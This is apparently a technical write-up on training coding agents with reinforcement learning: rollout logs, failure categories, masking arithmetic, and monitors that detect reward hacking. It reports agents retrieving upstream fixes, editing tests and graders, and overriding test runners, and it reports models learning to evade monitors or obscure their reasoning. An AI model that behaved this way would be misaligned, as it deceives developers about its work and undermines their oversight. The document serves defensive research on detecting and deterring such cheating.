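According to *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team logs commands, network requests, Git operations, opened and edited files, and the final patch. These records cover most kinds of cheating, but a developer who wants to diagnose crashes or faulty tests should also log the items in the last three rows of the table. The training system should write the log from outside the agent's container so that the agent can't edit it.

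Many agent programs store the conversation as text rather than tokens. When the training system converts this text back into tokens, it may split the words differently than the model did, so the update applies to tokens the model never produced. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* found this mismatch in about 40% of samples from tasks of around 200 turns. KAT-Coder's training now uses the model's original tokens, as does *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models. The log must also mark which tokens came from tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that training would otherwise reinforce command output as if the model had chosen it.

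Individual test results are more informative than an exit code. When the KAT-Coder developers build environments, they read the test program's structured output and accept an environment only if more than 90% of the expected tests appear and the results are reproducible. The same check helps after each rollout. The log should also keep the error message, because if every test is missing, the machine may have failed or the patch may contain a syntax error that stops the tests from loading.

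### Five outcomes

Developers can use such a log to sort rollouts into five groups. In the table, masking a rollout means leaving it out of the update, and quarantining a task means withdrawing it from training until someone checks it.

| Outcome | Typical evidence | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | All required tests ran and passed, and the log contains no suspicious step | Keep the 1 |
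| Honest failure | The tests ran, and the agent's own code made them fail | Keep the 0 |
| Infrastructure failure | A server error, full disk or lost connection interrupted the work or the grading | Re-run, or mask the rollout |
| Broken task | Many reasonable patches fail the same test, or the gold patch fails | Quarantine the task and mask its rollouts |
| Suspected hack | The agent fetched the fix, edited the tests or interfered with the grader | Penalise if the evidence is clear, otherwise mask and review |

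Broken tasks are hard to recognise from a single rollout. If an agent working on the bill-splitting app gives the spare penny to the last person, its patch fails, and the log looks like that of an honest failure. But if six of eight agents make the same choice and fail the same test, the test probably requires something the issue didn't specify. Developers can search the per-test results for this pattern, then have a person or a quality judge read the task. Some rollouts belong in two groups, since an agent may cheat because no correct patch can pass. The cheat should then get no reward, and the task still needs repair.

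It helps to divide honest failures further. *LEGO-RL* (2026), the paper on the open training system whose dependency cache rejected some correct patches, classifies every attempt on a fixed set of 500 validation tasks. The table compares the first and last of 26 validation checks during one training run.

| Outcome | First check | Last check |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | 63.8% | 68.6% |
| Edited the right file but didn't fix the issue | 26.2% | 21.8% |
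| Edited the wrong file | 6.4% | 3.0% |
| Repeated itself until the budget ran out | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Made no edit | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Environment or verifier failed | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The agent got better at finding the right file, but it got stuck in loops on 27 tasks, up from eight. The overall score would not have revealed this. Fixed rules assign these failure categories, some more reliably than others. The rules can identify an edit to the wrong file directly from the agent's actions, but they have to infer an exhausted budget from repetition.

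### When the infrastructure is at fault

Unlabelled infrastructure failures hampered the training of an earlier version of KAT-Coder. Training often crashed or improved only slowly, and the developers first blamed the algorithm and put considerable effort into tuning it. They then audited a sample of early rollouts and found that about 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works.

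Container images had nearly filled the disks, so the machines were almost constantly deleting files, and the resulting timeouts invalidated 6% to 7% of rollouts. A separate bug made some verifiers read the wrong system settings, which corrupted the verdicts on 6% to 7% of samples. After the developers fixed both problems, each rate fell below 1%. The overall sandbox error rate fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became about a tenth as common.

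In a method that compares rollouts in groups of eight, a 16% failure rate would affect about 75% of groups if the failures were independent, and a 2% rate would affect about 15%. Still, the experiments with artificial noise suggest that random wrong verdicts at a rate of 6% or 7% would not usually make training collapse. The failures that damaged the trajectory itself may have done more harm. In the worst cases, the agent saw no output for about 40 steps after a single fault. The developers also changed other parts of the training between versions, so the sandbox repairs may not explain the whole improvement.

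A timeout or crash can also be the agent's fault. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which trains agents in a simulated world of apps, gives a reward of 0 if the agent's code loops forever but excludes the rollout if the server crashes. Its developers know of no exact way to separate the two kinds of failure when an agent runs arbitrary code alongside the environment's own processes.

Developers disagree about how to treat rollouts that run out of memory. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), an open project on training data for agents, gives each container about two gigabytes of memory. It retries failed attempts up to three times and masks temporary infrastructure errors, but an agent that runs out of memory or time gets a reward of 0. *Orchard* (2026), an open training framework, retries crashes caused by a lack of resources with more memory and processor time, so that agents aren't punished for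 limits that were too tight. Under either rule, the log should include the limits that applied to each rollout.

### Masking and re-running

The effect of masking a rollout depends on whether the developer does it before or after calculating the mean reward. Suppose a server crash ends four of eight rollouts on a task and the other four pass. If the crashed rollouts score 0, the mean is 0.5, the passing rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the crashed ones get −1. Masking the crashed rollouts after this calculation removes the −1 but leaves the +1, so the update reinforces everything the passing agents did, even though no agent failed through its own actions. If the developer drops the crashed rollouts before calculating the mean, the remaining rewards are equal and there is no update. *Explore More, Drift Less* drops them first, and *ClawGym II* (2026), which trains agents inside existing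 agent programs, also excludes sandbox failures from both the mean and the update.

*SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a method for training research agents, masks rollouts that reach a limit on length or turns but deliberately still includes them in the group's mean. This is reasonable because running out of turns partly results from how the agent worked, whereas a server crash is not evidence about the agent.

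Masking leaves a small loophole, because an agent that happens to bring down the server avoids the negative advantage it would get for an ordinary failure. Training therefore makes crashes relatively more likely. Developers can watch for this by plotting the share of masked rollouts over time. If the share rises while the machines are healthy, the agent may be causing the failures.

Re-running recovers a rollout that masking would discard, but repeating a single command can be unsafe. If a command adds a line to a file and the connection then drops, retrying the command may add the line again. *Rufus-Air* therefore retries a command only when the error proves that it never started, and otherwise shows the agent an error it can recover from. Restarting the whole rollout in a fresh container avoids this problem.

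Developers should decide whether to re-run a rollout based on the cause of the failure, never on the verdict. If they look for infrastructure errors only among failed rollouts, a wrong patch may get a second chance to pass, while one that passed because of a faulty verifier keeps its reward.

### The Qwen Team's monitor

A successful hack produces a passing verdict instead of the error message that infrastructure errors usually leave, so developers have to look for it in the agent's behaviour. The Qwen Team first reviewed rollouts by a Qwen-Turbo model in environments where they had already deleted later commits and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. The table gives the share of rollouts with each behaviour and the pass rate of those rollouts. The overall pass rate was 59.99%.

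| Behaviour | Share of rollouts | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a solution, such as the original pull request's changes | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking for the fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Searching the repository's history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Writing the patch to suit the expected grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Changing tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
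| Changing the grader or test settings | 8.25% | 41.47% |

Retrieving a solution was uncommon, but it was the only behaviour with a pass rate far above the average. The Qwen Team concludes that securing the environment reduced the benefit of other shortcuts, such as changing the tests. The table is weak evidence for that conclusion, because agents tend to try shortcuts on hard tasks. If agents changed the grader mainly on tasks where honest work passes 20% of the time, a pass rate of 41% would still be a large advantage, and training would reinforce the behaviour. For the same reason, the table may understate the advantage of retrieving a solution. Comparing honest and shortcut rollouts on the same task would give better evidence.

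The team then added a monitor to the training that checks each trajectory against a list of patterns. Each pattern specifies the evidence to look for, the answer that might leak, and how to respond. In one of the paper's tasks, which comes from a tool for managing Cloudflare services, the agent worked out which pull request had fixed the issue and wrote a command to download its changes. The evidence for this pattern is the web address in the command, so the monitor can detect it without inferring what the agent intended.

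When a rollout matches a high-risk pattern, the system penalizes particular tokens rather than the whole rollout. It can then target the download itself without discouraging the useful debugging that came before it. The monitor also responds when the agent looks for an answer and then fails the tests.

The list has to change because the model finds new shortcuts as it improves. After each stage of training, the team samples recent trajectories, giving priority to those that passed or triggered the monitor. A reviewing agent reads them for new shortcuts, and the team adds any that recur to the list for the next stage.

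The team used three benchmarks to compare Qwen-Turbo models trained with and without the monitor. A pass counts as hacked if it triggered the monitor and clean otherwise, so the hacked and clean pass rates add up to the ordinary pass rate.

| Benchmark | Clean passes, without → with monitor | Hacked passes, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
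| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

The ordinary score fell by almost eight points while the clean score rose by 20. A developer who looked only at the ordinary score would have rejected the monitor. The model apparently learned to legitimately solve many of the tasks where it had been taking shortcuts, which fits the earlier finding that leaked answers often help with tasks the agent could solve anyway. In the training curves without the monitor, clean performance dropped sharply late in training, while the ordinary pass rate could stay high.

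The main weakness is that the same monitor was used both to train the model and to identify clean passes. Training rewards the model for avoiding the listed patterns, whether it works honestly or finds a hack that isn't on the list. Assuming the unmonitored model's clean passes were all honest, the whole improvement would be false if about a third of the monitored model's clean passes were undetected hacks. That seems unlikely, but a smaller share would be hard to rule out. An independent check would use audit tests, a monitor that wasn't used in training, or a sealed environment where the known hacks don't work.

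### How much detection is enough

No monitor catches everything, so it is useful to know how good one must be to make cheating unprofitable. Let h be the chance that honest work passes, e the chance that an exploit passes, and d the chance that the monitor catches a passing exploit. If a caught exploit gets 0, the expected reward for cheating is e(1 − d). This is lower than the reward for honest work only if

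d > 1 − h/e.

Suppose honest work passes 10% of the time and an exploit passes 70% of the time. For honest work to earn more reward on average, the monitor must catch more than 1 − 0.1/0.7, or about 86%, of passing exploits. If it catches only 80%, cheating still earns 0.14 on average, against 0.10 for honest work.

A penalty lowers this threshold. If a caught exploit receives −c instead of 0, the expected reward for cheating is e[(1 − d) − dc], and the condition becomes

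d > (1 − h/e) / (1 + c).

With a penalty of c = 1, the threshold in the example falls to about 43%, so catching half the exploits is enough. The table shows the required detection rate for tasks of different difficulty when an exploit passes 70% of the time.

| Honest pass rate | Caught exploits get 0 | Caught exploits get −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 14% |
| 30% | 57% | 29% |
| 10% | 86% | 43% |
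| 1% | 99% | 49% |

On the hardest tasks, removing the reward works only if the monitor is almost perfect. With a penalty of 1, a 50% detection rate is enough at any difficulty, because the required rate, (1 − h/e)/2, can't exceed one half.

These thresholds assume that the monitor catches every version of an exploit equally often. Suppose 90% of exploits are obvious and 10% are disguised, and the monitor catches 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the disguised ones. Its overall detection rate is 82%. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.56 for an obvious exploit but +0.56 for a disguised one, which is far more than for honest work. Training would eliminate the obvious version and make the disguised one more common. Developers therefore need to measure detection rates separately for each type of exploit, and to keep measuring them as the model changes.

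### The cost of false accusations

A larger penalty also makes the monitor's mistakes more harmful. Suppose two of eight rollouts produce correct patches legitimately, the other six fail, and the monitor wrongly flags one of the two successful rollouts as cheating. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Response to the accusation | Accused correct patch | Other correct patch | Each failed patch |
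|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Reward of −1 | −2.00 | +2.00 | 0.00 |
| Masked before calculating the mean | no update | +2.45 | −0.41 |

The penalty pushes the model away from a correct patch but not from the six wrong ones. Masking does much less damage when a patch is wrongly flagged as an exploit, but it doesn't discourage real exploits.

False positives are also common among flagged rollouts when cheating is rare. If 1% of passing rollouts are hacks, and the monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 2% of legitimate passes, only about 31% of the flagged rollouts are hacks. A sensible policy is to penalise rollouts with direct evidence of cheating, such as downloading the fix, and to mask doubtful cases, such as a search of the project's history, until someone has reviewed them.

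### Penalties and screening in practice

A small experiment shows both sides of this trade-off. Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 LeetCode problems, with a loophole that let a solution replace the function that ran the tests. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of attempts. Without countermeasures, it learned to exploit the loophole within about 100 steps in every run and ended up cheating about 79% of the time on new problems.

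The researchers compared two responses to a flagged solution. One subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer, and the other, called screening, left the solution out of the update. They ran each combination of response and monitor three times. With an error-free monitor, both responses held cheating below 1%, and the models became better at programming than one trained without the loophole. Screening was slightly less effective because it stops rewarding the exploit but does not penalize it. Under screening, the model kept trying to replace the function in otherwise correct solutions, which the monitor did not flag.

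With imperfect monitors, the penalty prevented cheating more reliably than screening did. The cheating rate rose above 20% in one run with the penalty and in four with screening. But screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more programming ability at the same level of accuracy, presumably because the penalty sometimes discouraged good code.

The one penalty run that failed illustrates the deterrence condition. The monitor was 90% accurate, and a correct answer earned 3 points plus 0.5 for proper formatting. A caught hack kept only the 0.5, while an undetected one earned 3.5, so a hack earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average. Most honest attempts at these problems failed and earned 0.5, less than the average hack. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have punished wrongly accused solutions more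 harshly.

Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well a monitor worked. A language-model judge classified only about half of the solutions correctly during training, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks, and penalizing the solutions it flagged still protected against hacking. Screening out flagged solutions failed in two of three runs because the judge wrongly removed so many honest solutions that the few hacks it missed had a large effect on each update.

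There were also signs that the model learned to avoid the monitors. In runs where cheating spread, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of training. In one of these runs, the model's answers became much longer, and the judge was worse at assessing long answers. Inoculation prompting gave modest protection, but its effect varied widely between runs. These results come from a small model with one simple exploit and its reasoning switched off, so the rates are unlikely to carry over to agents working in repositories.

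### Monitors that read the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a plan to cheat that would be hard to recognise from the commands. But penalising agents for what a monitor finds there can remove this evidence without stopping the cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that models trained under such a penalty could learn to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

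Penalties based on actions avoid some of this risk, because an agent can't download a fix without sending a request. Most of the behaviours in the Qwen Team's table leave traces in the commands or the patch. Writing a patch to suit the expected grader is an exception, because the evidence is the agent's reason for making the change. Developers can leave the agent's reasoning out of the reward and use it only to investigate suspicious rollouts and to estimate how many hacks the action monitor misses.

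That use also depends on the reasoning staying informative. A large group of researchers warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this evidence is imperfect and may be fragile, and urged developers to consider how their training choices affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two proxies for monitorability: how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what the written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. OpenAI expects both trends to make more capable models harder to monitor through their reasoning.

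The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December 2026 from tests of frontier models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A detection rate measured on one model may therefore overstate how often its successor would be caught, and a penalty that deterred the first model from cheating may be too small to deter the successor.
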